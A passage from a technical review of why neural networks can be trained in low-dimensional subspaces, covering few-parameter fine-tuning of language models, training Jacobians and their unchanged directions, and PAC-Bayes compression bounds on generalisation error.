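U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, truncated to its two largest singular values. The small matrices Pᵢ are random and fixed, and training changes only the numbers vᵢ, which many layers can share. TinyLoRA therefore trains in a fixed plane again, but the pretrained weights help determine the plane's directions.

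The choice of directions can matter as much as their number. *Label-free steering* (2026) compared nine subspaces of 3,584 dimensions, each in a different layer of a language model. Training accuracy was generally higher in subspaces that contained more of the gradient's squared length, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce written solutions, with reinforcement learning, in which it generated its own solutions and training favoured those with the right final answer. Training just 13 numbers raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning and to 83% with supervised fine-tuning. Training 120 raised it to 95% and 84% respectively. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least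 a million trained numbers.

They also trained the model by reinforcement learning on harder problems. The table shows its accuracy (%) on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, and its average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems. The first and last rows come from an earlier study.

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
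| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| 6,272 | 91.9 | 78.0 | 53.8 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

Here the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Some of the 15-point gain in that experiment may therefore have come from the model adjusting to the format of the prompts and answers. The gain on MATH-500 is harder to explain this way, since training 13 numbers produced 10 of the 13.6 points gained by full fine-tuning.

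Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs fewer trained numbers than supervised fine-tuning because it has less information to fit. Supervised fine-tuning has to fit every token of a written solution, including wording that does not matter, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. This may explain the difference between the two methods, but not why 13 numbers are enough, because three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts each could supply up to 90,000 bits, and 13 numbers of 16 bits hold 208. Morris and colleagues also suggest that the model already contains the necessary knowledge and training only has to change its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

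If so, the result should depend on the model, and it does. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many as Llama to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. With so few numbers to set, researchers can also search for good values without gradients. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues did this for ten models in *How Low Can You Go* (2026). With four or fewer trained numbers, the search matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning while using about 30% of the computation.

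Other studies of reinforcement learning use larger subspaces. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), LoRA adapters with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the model learned to imitate four fully trained models on only 100 problems. They matched those models' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that training a random 1% of the weights matched full training, and that a vast number of different selections would work. Like the results with random planes, this suggests that good solutions are plentiful around a pretrained model.

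### Why fine-tuning needs fewer dimensions

Pretrained networks can be trained in smaller subspaces partly because their weights are probably much closer to a good solution for the new task than random starting weights are, so the low-loss region spans a wider angle as seen from the starting point. The experiments by Larsen and colleagues support this, since a few steps of ordinary training were enough to lower the threshold dimension. But those steps used the same task, whereas pretraining uses a different one. Pretraining may also change the shape of the loss around the weights, so that fewer directions need correcting.

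The intrinsic dimension also leaves out the information already in the starting weights. The 207 numbers for RoBERTa-Large describe a change to 355 million pretrained weights and are useless without them. The digit classifier starts from random weights, so its 750 numbers have to encode everything it learns from the data. LoRA's results fit this difference. It often works well for fine-tuning, but it did clearly worse than ordinary training when Zhao and colleagues used it to train a language model from scratch.

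The 90% rule can exaggerate the difference. In the table for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full fine-tuning reached 91.7% on GSM8K, and 90% of that is 82.5%. The model scored 88.2% before fine-tuning, so by this rule its intrinsic dimension is zero. Measuring the share of the improvement avoids this problem. Averaged over the six sets, training 13 numbers gave 66% of the improvement and training 196 gave 87%.

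Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown that ordinary SGD operates within such a low-dimensional space, although they thought experiments suggested that it did. Ordinary SGD cannot stay in the random subspaces they sampled. A random 207-dimensional subspace contains less than a millionth of the squared length of the change that ordinary fine-tuning makes to RoBERTa-Large.

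## The directions that training leaves unchanged

Experiments with random planes restrict training in advance and test whether it still works. Belrose and Scherlis instead let training run normally and measured how the final weights depend on the starting ones. Let f(θ₀) be the weights that a complete run produces from the starting weights θ₀. The training Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of f, so its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which final weight i changes with starting weight j. For a small change δ to the start,

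f(θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jδ

If σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ is a term in the singular value decomposition of J, a small change of length ε along vᵢ at the start of training becomes a change of length σᵢε along uᵢ at the end. Training amplifies the change if σᵢ is above 1 and shrinks it if σᵢ is below 1. Training leaves the change unaltered only if σᵢ is 1 and uᵢ equals vᵢ. The second condition is needed because a rotation can change every direction even though all its singular values are 1.

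### From one step to a whole run

A full-batch step takes θ to θ − ηg, so the Jacobian of one step is I − ηH. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of T steps is the product

J = (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH₁)(I − ηH₀)

where H_t is the Hessian after t steps.

For a quadratic loss ½θᵀHθ, the Hessian is constant and the gradient is Hθ. With extremely small steps, the weights follow dθ/dt = −Hθ, so θ(t) = exp(−Ht)θ₀. Then J = exp(−Ht), and its singular values are the factors e^(−λt) from the opening section, one for each eigenvalue λ of H. A flat direction has λ = 0, so its singular value is exactly 1 however long training lasts. In the three-weight example, the singular values at t = 5 are practically 0 along a, 0.007 along b and 1 along c.

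For this loss, the rank of J − I equals the rank of H, which is 2 in the example. Belrose and Scherlis propose using the rank of J − I to measure the dimensionality of training, since it still makes sense when the Hessian changes during the run. In practice, this requires deciding which singular values count as 1. A direction with curvature 0.0001 has singular value 0.9995 at t = 5, but a much longer run would shrink that value towards zero.

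If the loss is convex and the steps are small enough to be stable, no factor I − ηH can lengthen a vector, so no singular value exceeds 1. With negative curvature, singular values can exceed 1. For example, if the curvature along a direction is −10 and the learning rate is 0.01, each step multiplies a change in that direction by 1.1, and 50 steps multiply it by about 117.

### The spectrum of a small network

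Belrose and Scherlis computed the Jacobian J for a network with 64 inputs, one hidden layer of 64 neurons and 10 outputs. The network has 4,810 weights, so J has 23 million entries. They trained the network on the UCI digits, a set of 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, using SGD with momentum for 25 epochs, by which point the training loss was close to zero. They updated the derivatives along with the weights at every step, so the memory required did not grow with the length of the run.

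The network was then retrained from a fixed random start, with its weights allowed to move only in k chosen singular directions. The table gives the approximate size of each group and the k at which this restricted training became effective.

| Group | Directions in the group | Singular values | k needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 500 | Up to orders of magnitude above 1 | 750 to 1,000 |
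| Unchanged | 3,000 | Extremely close to 1 | 4,000 |
| Contracted | 750 | Below 1 | 300 |

The groups have no sharp boundaries, and several hundred directions fall between them. For the unchanged group, Belrose and Scherlis added directions in order of how close their singular values were to 1, so by k = 4,000 they had included about 1,000 directions from outside the group. Training in the unchanged subspace made no progress, but training in the roughly 1,800 directions perpendicular to it worked about as well as ordinary training.

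Finding the 300 contracted directions requires differentiating through a full training run, so their number is not directly comparable with an intrinsic dimension. But it makes sense that these directions are useful, because training can erase a change to the initial weights only if the loss pulls the weights back towards particular values.

In the unchanged directions, the starting and final singular vectors were nearly identical, so small changes to the starting weights kept both their direction and their length through training. Such a change can persist even in directions where training moves the weights, so Belrose and Scherlis also measured how far the weights moved and found little movement along these directions.

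They tested larger changes by retraining from altered starting weights. Along one random unchanged direction, the change in the final weights matched the prediction from J for starting changes of length 0.001 to 1,000. Under common initialisation schemes, the whole weight vector of such a network has a length of only about 5 to 12. Along the most amplified direction, the prediction failed at a length between 0.1 and 1. Above a length of 1, most of the change in the final weights was in directions other than the predicted one.

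### The two meanings of "bulk"

Song and colleagues found that training restricted to "the bulk" works, whereas Belrose and Scherlis found that it fails. The results are compatible because the two groups use "bulk" to mean different subspaces.

In the 4,810-weight network with ten classes, the Hessian's bulk subspace would have 4,800 dimensions. The unchanged subspace has about 3,000, and training acts only in the other 1,810 or so. Removing the ten steepest directions leaves at least 1,800 of these, which is plenty for training to continue.

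Another difference is that Song and colleagues recomputed the Hessian's bulk at every step, while the unchanged subspace depends on the combined effect of all the steps and stays fixed during restricted training.

### How the inputs determine the unchanged directions

Some directions are unchanged because they correspond to weights from pixels that are zero in every training image. The gradients for these weights are always zero, so the weights never move. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that several pixels are never used in the validation images of the digits data. A pixel that is also unused in training contributes 64 unchanged directions, one for each hidden neuron.

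The same reasoning applies to combinations of pixels. If two pixels always have equal values, raising one's weight and lowering the other's by the same amount doesn't change the neuron's output. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) describes such a "frozen subspace" in linear networks. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that in a linear classifier, gradient descent never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to all the data.

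If this explanation is right, the unchanged subspace should depend much more on the images than on the labels or the random start. Belrose and Scherlis tested all three. They measured similarity by the average cosine of the principal angles, which are the angles between the best-matched directions of two subspaces. Any two 3,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,810-dimensional space share at least 1,190 dimensions, so the average has to be compared with that of random subspaces of the same size. The unchanged subspaces from two random starts were much more similar than random ones. The subspace also stayed similar when they shuffled the labels. When they replaced the images with white noise, in which every pixel varies independently, very few singular values close to 1 remained.

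They also looked for directions that have almost no effect on the predicted log-probabilities before training. For the digit test images, they found 597 such directions, separated from the rest by a sharp drop in the singular values. The directions with the least effect overlapped strongly with the unchanged subspace. For white noise, they found only 65, which is the number of independent ways to raise all ten output scores equally by changing the weights from the 64 hidden neurons and the output biases. Raising all the scores equally never changes a probability.

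The 597 directions are only about a fifth of the 3,000 that training leaves unchanged. Most of the others presumably have too small an effect for 25 epochs of training to change them, so the count might fall in a longer run.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

To see whether the unchanged directions matter for predictions, Belrose and Scherlis moved the trained weights by one unit along each singular direction. They measured the effect by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they change more. On ordinary test images, steps along the unchanged directions had almost no effect, while steps along the amplified and contracted directions clearly changed the predictions. On white-noise images, all three groups had effects of about the same size. On digits with inverted colours, the difference between the unchanged directions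 and the others also mostly disappeared.

For example, suppose a corner pixel is 0 in every ordinary digit and 1 after inversion, and its weight to some hidden neuron starts at 0.3. After training, the weight is still 0.3, which contributes nothing on ordinary digits but adds 0.3 to the neuron's input on every inverted one. If the weight had started at −0.3, the trained network would have made the same predictions on ordinary digits but different ones on inverted digits.

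Part of a network's behaviour far from its training data can come from its random initial weights. Testing on images similar to the training data cannot reveal these effects, and further training on the same data does not remove them. Weight decay would shrink them because it acts on every weight, including those that don't affect the loss. The experiment measured how much predictions changed, but not whether they became less accurate.

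In the linear networks of Advani and Saxe, frozen directions cause errors even on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Let the network have N weights and P training examples, with P smaller than N, and suppose that the inputs are random and the labels contain no noise. If the correct weights have variance σ_w² and the starting weights have variance σ₀², the average squared error after long training is

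(1 − P/N)(σ_w² + σ₀²)

With half as many examples as weights and σ_w² = 1, the error is 0.5 when the weights start at zero and 1.0 when they start with variance 1. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes an algorithm that shrinks the weights in the frozen directions, after which the test error no longer depends on the size of the starting weights.

The digit network does not have this problem because new digits use nearly the same combinations of pixels as the training digits. In the linear model, the inputs are spread equally in all directions, so every new example has a part that the training examples did not cover.

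### Evidence from larger networks

Belrose and Scherlis also computed the Jacobian of LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 61,706 weights, after three epochs of training on MNIST with Adam. The Jacobian has 3.8 billion entries, and finding its singular values took hundreds of CPU-days. Most of these values were again very close to 1. But they did not have time to compute the singular vectors, so the result does not show that the corresponding directions stayed the same or had little effect on predictions.

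Later work has mostly studied related subspaces without computing the full Jacobian. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) found that full-batch training of four-layer networks barely changed the weights in one subspace of each layer. These networks began with small, specially structured weights, so the result may not hold for the usual random initialisation.

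In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) looked for weight changes that leave a network's outputs constant on a given set of images. If the set includes all the training data, plain gradient descent does not move the weights in these directions, because the loss has no slope along them. Their main network had three hidden layers of 128 neurons and classified MNIST images that PCA had reduced to 256 numbers each. They trained it with Adam and analysed it on 10,000 of the training images.

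In the second and third hidden layers, 16% to 64% of the dimensions had no first-order effect on the outputs once the network had fitted its training data well. Changes that cancel on every input to the layer, like those for unused pixels, accounted for at most 7%. Many of the others came from ReLU neurons that were inactive on some images. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative, so a change to its incoming weights leaves the outputs unchanged if it cancels on the images that activate the neuron, unless the change is large enough to activate the neuron on other images.

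These subspaces persisted late in training. When the training error had fallen to 0.1%, more than 99% of each hidden layer's subspace, measured by squared length, already lay within that layer's subspace at epoch 500. Lanzillotta and Hofmann leave open why the subspaces persist and grow. The size of the subspaces depends on the architecture. In the second layer, the share of unchanged directions rose from 6.7% at a width of 32 to 87.9% at a width of 256, but fell from 79.9% to zero when the number of hidden layers rose from two to five. Partial tests on a ResNet-50 and a large image transformer found many unchanged directions in the final layers.

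On pure noise images, 99.9% of the subspace in the second layer and 98.9% in the third still had no first-order effect, which seems to conflict with the digit experiments. One possible reason is that PCA removes most of the unused pixel combinations before the images reach the network. Another is that most weights in the digit network connect directly to pixels, while the second and third layers receive only the outputs of earlier neurons. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

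Other studies have followed the amplified directions. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained two copies of a network on identical batches after slightly changing the weights of one. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different low-loss regions, with higher loss on the straight line between them. The effect shrank quickly as they moved the change later in training.

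Training can be this sensitive and still leave a large subspace unchanged. In the 4,810-weight network, a random change has a component in the 500 amplified directions that is about 32% as long as the whole change, and a component in the 3,000 unchanged directions that is about 79% as long. If training amplified the first component a hundredfold, it would become about 40 times as long as the second, and the unchanged directions would contribute very little to the distance between the copies.

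*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the product of step Jacobians to language models with 77 million and 1.5 billion weights. Adam's running averages also affect later steps, so the method tracks changes to these as well as to the weights. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) derives a similar product. In the smaller model, Liu and colleagues used the product to identify step 2,000 as sensitive and step 4,000 as insensitive. They then made tiny changes at each of these steps and trained for another 1,000 steps. The most likely next token changed in about 27% of cases after the changes at step 2,000, but in only 1% to 1.5% after those at step 4,000. Their method follows one direction at a time over a few steps, so it cannot count the directions that a language model's training leaves unchanged.

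## What a low dimension can prove about error on new data

A low dimension helps limit a network's error on new data if it gives the trained network a short description, but it does not limit the error by itself. There are few short descriptions, and a learner that chooses among few networks is unlikely to find one that fits its training examples by luck.

### From description length to a guarantee

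Suppose someone chooses a classifier before seeing any data. Let R be its true error, the probability that it misclassifies a new example, and let R̂ be its error on n independent training examples from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that R exceeds R̂ by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²).

Training breaks this argument because it chooses the network after looking at the examples. The inequality has to hold for every candidate network at once, which we can arrange with a code:

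1. Before seeing the data, fix a code that writes each candidate network h as a string of K(h) bits, so that no string is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−K(h)) then add up to at most 1.
2. Allow the inequality to fail for network h with probability δ·2^(−K(h)). The probability that it fails for any network is then at most δ.
3. Set exp(−2nε²) equal to δ·2^(−K(h)) and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network therefore satisfies

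R ≤ R̂ + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where K is the network's own code length. Neither the number of weights nor the capacity of the whole set of networks appears in the bound.

This is the simplest case of a PAC-Bayes bound. Such bounds start from a prior, a probability distribution over networks fixed before the data arrive, and they grow with the distance between the prior and the result of training. A code of K bits corresponds to a prior probability of 2^(−K), which gives the term K ln 2. If training ends in a region of equally good networks, drawing one at random from the region gives a smaller term than specifying one exactly. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) combined both ideas with standard methods for shrinking networks and obtained the first error bound below 100% for ImageNet.

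Suppose n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. A network described by 1,000 coordinates at 4 bits each has K = 4,000, and the square root is 0.167. If the network misclassifies 10% of its training images, its true error is at most about 27%, with 95% confidence. A network described by 60,000 weights at 32 bits each has K = 1,920,000, which adds 365 percentage points, so the bound is useless. Even one bit per weight would add 64 points. To bring the added term down to 5 points, the description would have to fit into 356 bits, or 89 coordinates at 4 bits each.

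### Why a random plane is cheap to describe

A random seed and the coordinates z are enough to rebuild a network trained in a random plane, θ = θ₀ + Pz. The code therefore doesn't need to list the entries of P, which has 60 million entries for 60,000 weights and 1,000 dimensions. The seed doesn't depend on the data, so it adds nothing to the code's length if everyone agrees on it in advance. Including a 32-bit seed in the code would loosen the bound in the example by less than 0.1 points.

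Choices made using the data increase the number of bits needed to describe the model, but usually by very little. For example, keeping the best of 1,024 seeds adds 10 bits. The same applies to choosing the dimension after seeing how well each one works.

The directions of a trajectory plane come from a training run that used the labels, so the code has to include them, which makes it long. For the largest 40-dimensional plane of Li, Tan and colleagues, the directions would add more than 8,000 percentage points to the error bound, even at one bit per number. A better code might describe the plane in fewer bits, but a dimension of 40 doesn't guarantee that one exists.

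### Bounds for image classifiers

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, turned random-plane training into a compression method. After training the d coordinates, they rounded each one to one of L levels, and kept training the coordinates and the levels together for another 30 epochs. They then gave shorter codes to the levels that occurred more often. If H is the average number of bits per coordinate under an ideal code, the total is at most about

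dH + L(16 + log₂ d) + 2

bits, where the middle term stores the levels and their frequencies.

Their best CIFAR-10 network used 3,500 dimensions and seven levels. H is then at most log₂ 7, or 2.81, so the code takes at most about 10,000 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes. In the formula above this adds 26 points. Their bound on the error was 58.2%, so the other 32 points or so come from mistakes on the training images. (They used a somewhat tighter formula, but it gives nearly the same split.)

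The table gives their results at 95% confidence. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing and SVHN photographs of house numbers. For the pretrained networks, θ₀ came from training on a different dataset. The last column comes from a simple check on held-out data, in which Lotfi and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on 50% or 80% of the training data and bounded its error using its mistakes on the rest.

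| Dataset | Dimensions | Code (KB) | Bound, random start (%) | Bound, pretrained start (%) | Bound from held-out data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 0.4 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,500 | 0.8 | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| SVHN | 3,500 | 1.3 | 36.1 | 29.1 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,500 | 1.2 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 4.1 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | – | 46.3 | 93.5 | – | 40.9 |

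Networks trained on all the data do better still. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, measured test errors of 0.5% on MNIST and 5.8% on CIFAR-10. Li, Tan and colleagues found that ordinary SGD had an error of about 23% on CIFAR-100, with the best network quoted earlier, and about 30% on ImageNet. The networks differ between studies, but the gaps between the bounds and the measured errors are too large for that to matter. The compression bound for CIFAR-10 is about ten times the error of a good network. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the bounds are only just below the error rates of guessing, which are 99% and 99.9% respectively.

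The plane itself accounts for much of the improvement over earlier bounds. Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning, which sets many weights to zero, and kept the rounding and coding the same. The code for MNIST grew from 0.4 to 6.5 kilobytes and the bound rose to 47.9%. For CIFAR-10, the code grew to 57.8 kilobytes and the bound reached 100%.

The bounds also follow some known patterns in generalisation. Convolutional networks had better bounds than fully connected ones on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but lost this advantage when the pixels were shuffled. Networks designed to respect rotations had better bounds on rotated digits. But the bounds do not reflect the usual effect of network size. When Lotfi and colleagues widened a network well beyond the point where it had as many weights as training images, its code grew slowly and the bound got worse, although larger networks usually generalise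 better.

The pretrained networks have better bounds because the code describes only the change from θ₀. The bound is valid because θ₀ does not depend on the new training data, but it does not explain why pretraining works. Lotfi and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they trained θ₀ on part of the same dataset and chose the dimension that gave the best bound on the rest. The best dimension was zero on all six datasets, so compression contributed nothing and the bound was just the held-out check in the last column. They therefore argue that only bounds with a prior independent of the data can explain the whole of learning.

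### Bounds for language models

The random plane also gives bounds for fine-tuned language models. SubLoRA, which Lotfi and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a LoRA adapter within a random plane of its weight space. Bazinet and colleagues used it to adapt DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge whether product reviews were positive. The encoded adapter took up about 2 kilobytes. The adapted model had a test loss of 0.015 and a bound of 0.027, on a scale with a maximum of 0.18. As with the image classifiers, this bound covers only what the model learned after pretraining.

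For pretraining itself, the best recent bounds do not use a plane. In 2025, Finzi and colleagues obtained bounds for large language models by rounding every weight to about 4 bits. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give the result in this form:

R ≤ R̂ + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

Here R and R̂ are the average loss per token on new and training text, V is the vocabulary size, and Σ measures how much the loss varies. C is the code length per training token, approximately K ln 2 / D for D tokens.

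A common recipe uses 20 training tokens per weight. At 4 bits per weight, C is about 0.14. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and Σ set to zero, the bound adds about 2.0 to the loss, whereas guessing every token with equal probability gives a total loss of 10.8. At one bit per weight, the bound would add about 0.6. The number of weights cancels because a larger model has a longer code but also trains on more text in proportion. The bound therefore improves with model size only if the code uses fewer bits per weight in larger models.

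Qiu and colleagues achieve this by describing how to train a model instead of listing its weights:

1. A student model generates candidate batches of text, using random numbers from a known seed.
2. A teacher model, which trains on real text, selects one candidate by a rule that makes the selected text follow the teacher's own distribution.
3. The code records the number of the selected candidate, and the student trains on it. Then the process repeats.

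Anyone with the seed and the recorded numbers can repeat the training and recover the student, without the teacher or the real text. Each selection takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions, so the code stays short if the two distributions stay close.

For models trained with 20 tokens per weight, the code took about one bit per weight, and less as the models grew. The bounds were better than those from 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding does no harm. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total to reach a given loss, the opposite of what Lotfi and colleagues had found with random planes. The bound covers only the student, not a model trained directly on real text.

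The student in this method can move through all of weight space, so a short description does not require a small subspace. For large language models, this method currently gives better bounds than those that use a small subspace.

### Low-dimensional features

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, do use low-dimensional structure, but in a network's features instead of in the path of its weights. The features at a layer are the outputs of its neurons. If the features of different images vary mainly in a few directions, most changes to the next layer's weights have little effect on the network's output. For fully connected networks, Li and Xu bound the gap between test and training loss by roughly

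√((1/n) Σ_l (d_l + d_{l−1}) r_l)

where d_l is the width of layer l and r_l is the effective number of directions in the features that enter it. Constants and some logarithms are left out.

The two widths correspond to two sets of numbers. Describing how the weights of layer l act on r_l feature directions takes about d_l·r_l numbers, and specifying those directions takes about another d_{l−1}·r_l. The second set is needed because the directions depend on the training data, as those of a trajectory plane do.

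In a fully connected MNIST network with layers 4,096 neurons wide, some layers received features with only about 12 effective directions. This reduces the count for such a layer from 16.8 million weights to about 98,000 numbers. But dividing by the 60,000 training images and taking the square root gives 1.28, so one such layer alone pushes the bound above 100%.

The values for whole networks are far larger. For residual networks on CIFAR-10, the total complexity fell from 8.8 million with 20 layers to 2.6 million with 110, while the actual gap between test and training error fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points. Even the lower complexity would give a bound of about 720 points, before the constants. For MNIST networks, the complexity also fell as width increased, but the actual gap showed no clear trend. The theory may provide a useful measure of complexity, but it does not yet give a numerical guarantee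 for these networks. Computing the bound from the training data alone also requires the training features to represent those of new data well enough, which Li and Xu leave as an open problem.

### When the labels depend on a few directions

None of these results shows that training itself moves the weights into a small subspace and that this reduces the error. Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, prove both for a simple problem. Their theorem has five main assumptions:

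- Each input consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers.
- The label depends on the input only through its components along k directions u₁, …, u_k, apart from independent noise.
- The network has one hidden layer of m neurons, and SGD trains only the weights from the inputs to those neurons.
- Every step uses a new example, so T steps use T examples.
- Weight decay is stronger than a certain threshold.

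They also restrict the activation function and the loss, but they allow ReLU neurons with losses whose slope is bounded, such as the logistic loss.

The proof starts from Stein's lemma. For a standard Gaussian vector x and a smooth function f, the average of x·f(x) equals the average gradient of f. The loss gradient for a neuron's weights is an average of this kind, with an f that depends on x only through its components along the neurons' weight vectors and the directions u₁, …, u_k. The gradient of f is therefore a combination of those vectors. Put the neurons' weight vectors in the rows of a matrix W and the k directions in the rows of U. With weight decay of strength λ, the average gradient is

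(M + λI)W + BU

for some matrices M and B that depend on the current weights.

Now let W⊥ be the part of W outside the span of the k directions. The term BU lies inside the span, so one step on the average gradient gives

W⊥ ← (I − η(M + λI))W⊥

If λ is large enough, every such step shrinks W⊥ by at least a fixed proportion. Mini-batch noise keeps pushing the weights out of the span, but if the learning rate decreases suitably, the typical length of a neuron's weights outside the span falls in proportion to √(d/T).

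Without weight decay, M may have directions along which the weights don't shrink, so part of their random starting values can remain. This happened in a simulation with 1,000 neurons and two input dimensions, where the label depended on one direction. The neurons' weights converged to that direction with weight decay, but not without it.

Once the weights are close to the span, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues bound the difference between the loss on new data and the loss on the T training examples by a constant times

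√(kd/T)

With d = 1,000, k = 5 and T = 500,000, the bound is 0.1, leaving out its constant. If the label depended on all 1,000 directions, it would be 1.4. The low dimension explains this difference, but not why the bound does not depend on the number of neurons, since that is true even when k equals d. The constant is unspecified, so the result shows how the error scales but does not give a percentage.

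The two losses can be close even when the network has learned nothing. For example, if weight decay shrank all the weights to zero, they would still lie in the span. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues therefore prove separately that a ReLU network can learn when the label is an increasing function of the input's component along a single direction, plus noise. The number of examples it needs grows almost in proportion to d, even if the function is a polynomial of high degree. By contrast, a large class of methods that use fixed features needs a number of examples that grows as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to the polynomial's degree.

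This small subspace differs from the four kinds that other studies have measured. The weights start mostly outside it, and training has to remove the component that lies outside, so the path ends close to the subspace but is not confined to it. The requirement that every example be new also excludes the situation behind the generalisation puzzle, where a network trains on the same 50,000 images many times and could memorise them. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues list Gaussian inputs, strong weight decay and separate training of the two layers as limitations to remove in future work.

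### From these theorems to ordinary training

The compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues apply to networks that they trained in a chosen plane and then rounded. The total movement of ordinary SGD lies almost entirely outside a random plane chosen in advance, and the resulting network is much more accurate. On CIFAR-10, the compressed network misclassified about 32% of its training images, by the estimate above, while an ordinary network misclassifies about 6% of new ones. The bound explains why a mediocre network does not do much worse on new images than on its training images, but not why the ordinary network does so well. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether their results can be extended to uncompressed networks.

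Bazinet and colleagues extend such bounds to an ordinary network f by comparing its predictions with those of a compressed network h. Whenever f is wrong about an image, either h is wrong too or the two networks disagree. The error of f is therefore at most the error of h plus the rate of disagreement, which can be estimated from new images without labels.

With compressed networks from SubLoRA, this gave an error bound of 3.5% for an ordinary MNIST network, whose test error was 0.5%. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the bound was 35.1% and the test error was 5.8%. About 20 points of the CIFAR-10 bound came from the compressed network and 15 from disagreement.

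These are real guarantees for ordinary networks, but low dimension contributes little to them. Bazinet and colleagues pretrained the CIFAR-10 stand-in on half of the training images before compression. The best bound with compression came from a code of about 0.03 kilobytes, which improved the network only slightly, if at all, over its pretrained version. They got a better bound, 17.4%, without compression, by training the stand-in on a random subset of the images and testing it on the others. The method also doesn't depend on the path f took through weight space, so it would work equally well if f had used every available direction.

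The compression bounds do not require mini-batch noise. When Lotfi and colleagues repeated their random-plane training with full-batch gradient descent instead of SGD, the best error bound changed from 11.6% to 11.2% on MNIST and from 74.7% to 75.3% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For the smaller convolutional network that gave the best CIFAR-10 bound, the bound rose from 58.2% to 61.4%. But the experimenters confined both methods to the plane, so the comparison cannot show whether any confinement that arises naturally in ordinary SGD would help.

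To explain generalisation by confinement, we would need a small set of networks that contains the result of ordinary training and that we can specify without the labels, or in few bits. The k-direction problem meets this requirement because the task fixes the directions, regardless of which examples the learner sees. In ordinary training, the unchanged subspace of Belrose and Scherlis might come closest, since it depends mainly on the images and we could estimate it from separate unlabelled ones. But in their network of 4,810 weights, it leaves about 1,800 directions in which training acts. Even if 4 bits per direction were enough to describe the result, the formula would require about 63,000 training examples to reduce the added term to 20 percentage points.

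## Whether the small subspace accounts for generalisation in practice

The claim that small subspaces could explain generalisation comes mainly from Li, Tan and colleagues, who suggested that having only a few independent variables might explain good performance even when the training set is not very large. Gur-Ari and colleagues mostly discussed optimisation, and said only that the steep eigenvectors might be related to the features a network extracts. Song and colleagues left generalisation for future work, apart from one preliminary test in which they trained a fully connected network on the full MNIST training set at a learning rate of 0.01. With bulk-only training, test accuracy rose much as it did with SGD, but with dominant-only training it stopped improving.

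In that test, accuracy on new images followed the training loss. The test shows which directions reduce the loss, but not why reducing it on one set of images helps with others. Training on random labels separates fitting from generalisation, because a network can fit random labels without learning anything that applies to new images.

### Random labels and the steep directions

When Gur-Ari and colleagues trained networks on random labels, the Hessian H still had ten large eigenvalues, and the gradient g still lay mostly along the corresponding eigenvectors. They used the cosine between g and Hg as a proxy for this alignment. Late in training, it averaged 0.86 in the fully connected MNIST network, compared with 0.96 or 0.97 with real labels. It was also 0.86 in the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, compared with 0.89 and 0.93 in two runs with real labels.

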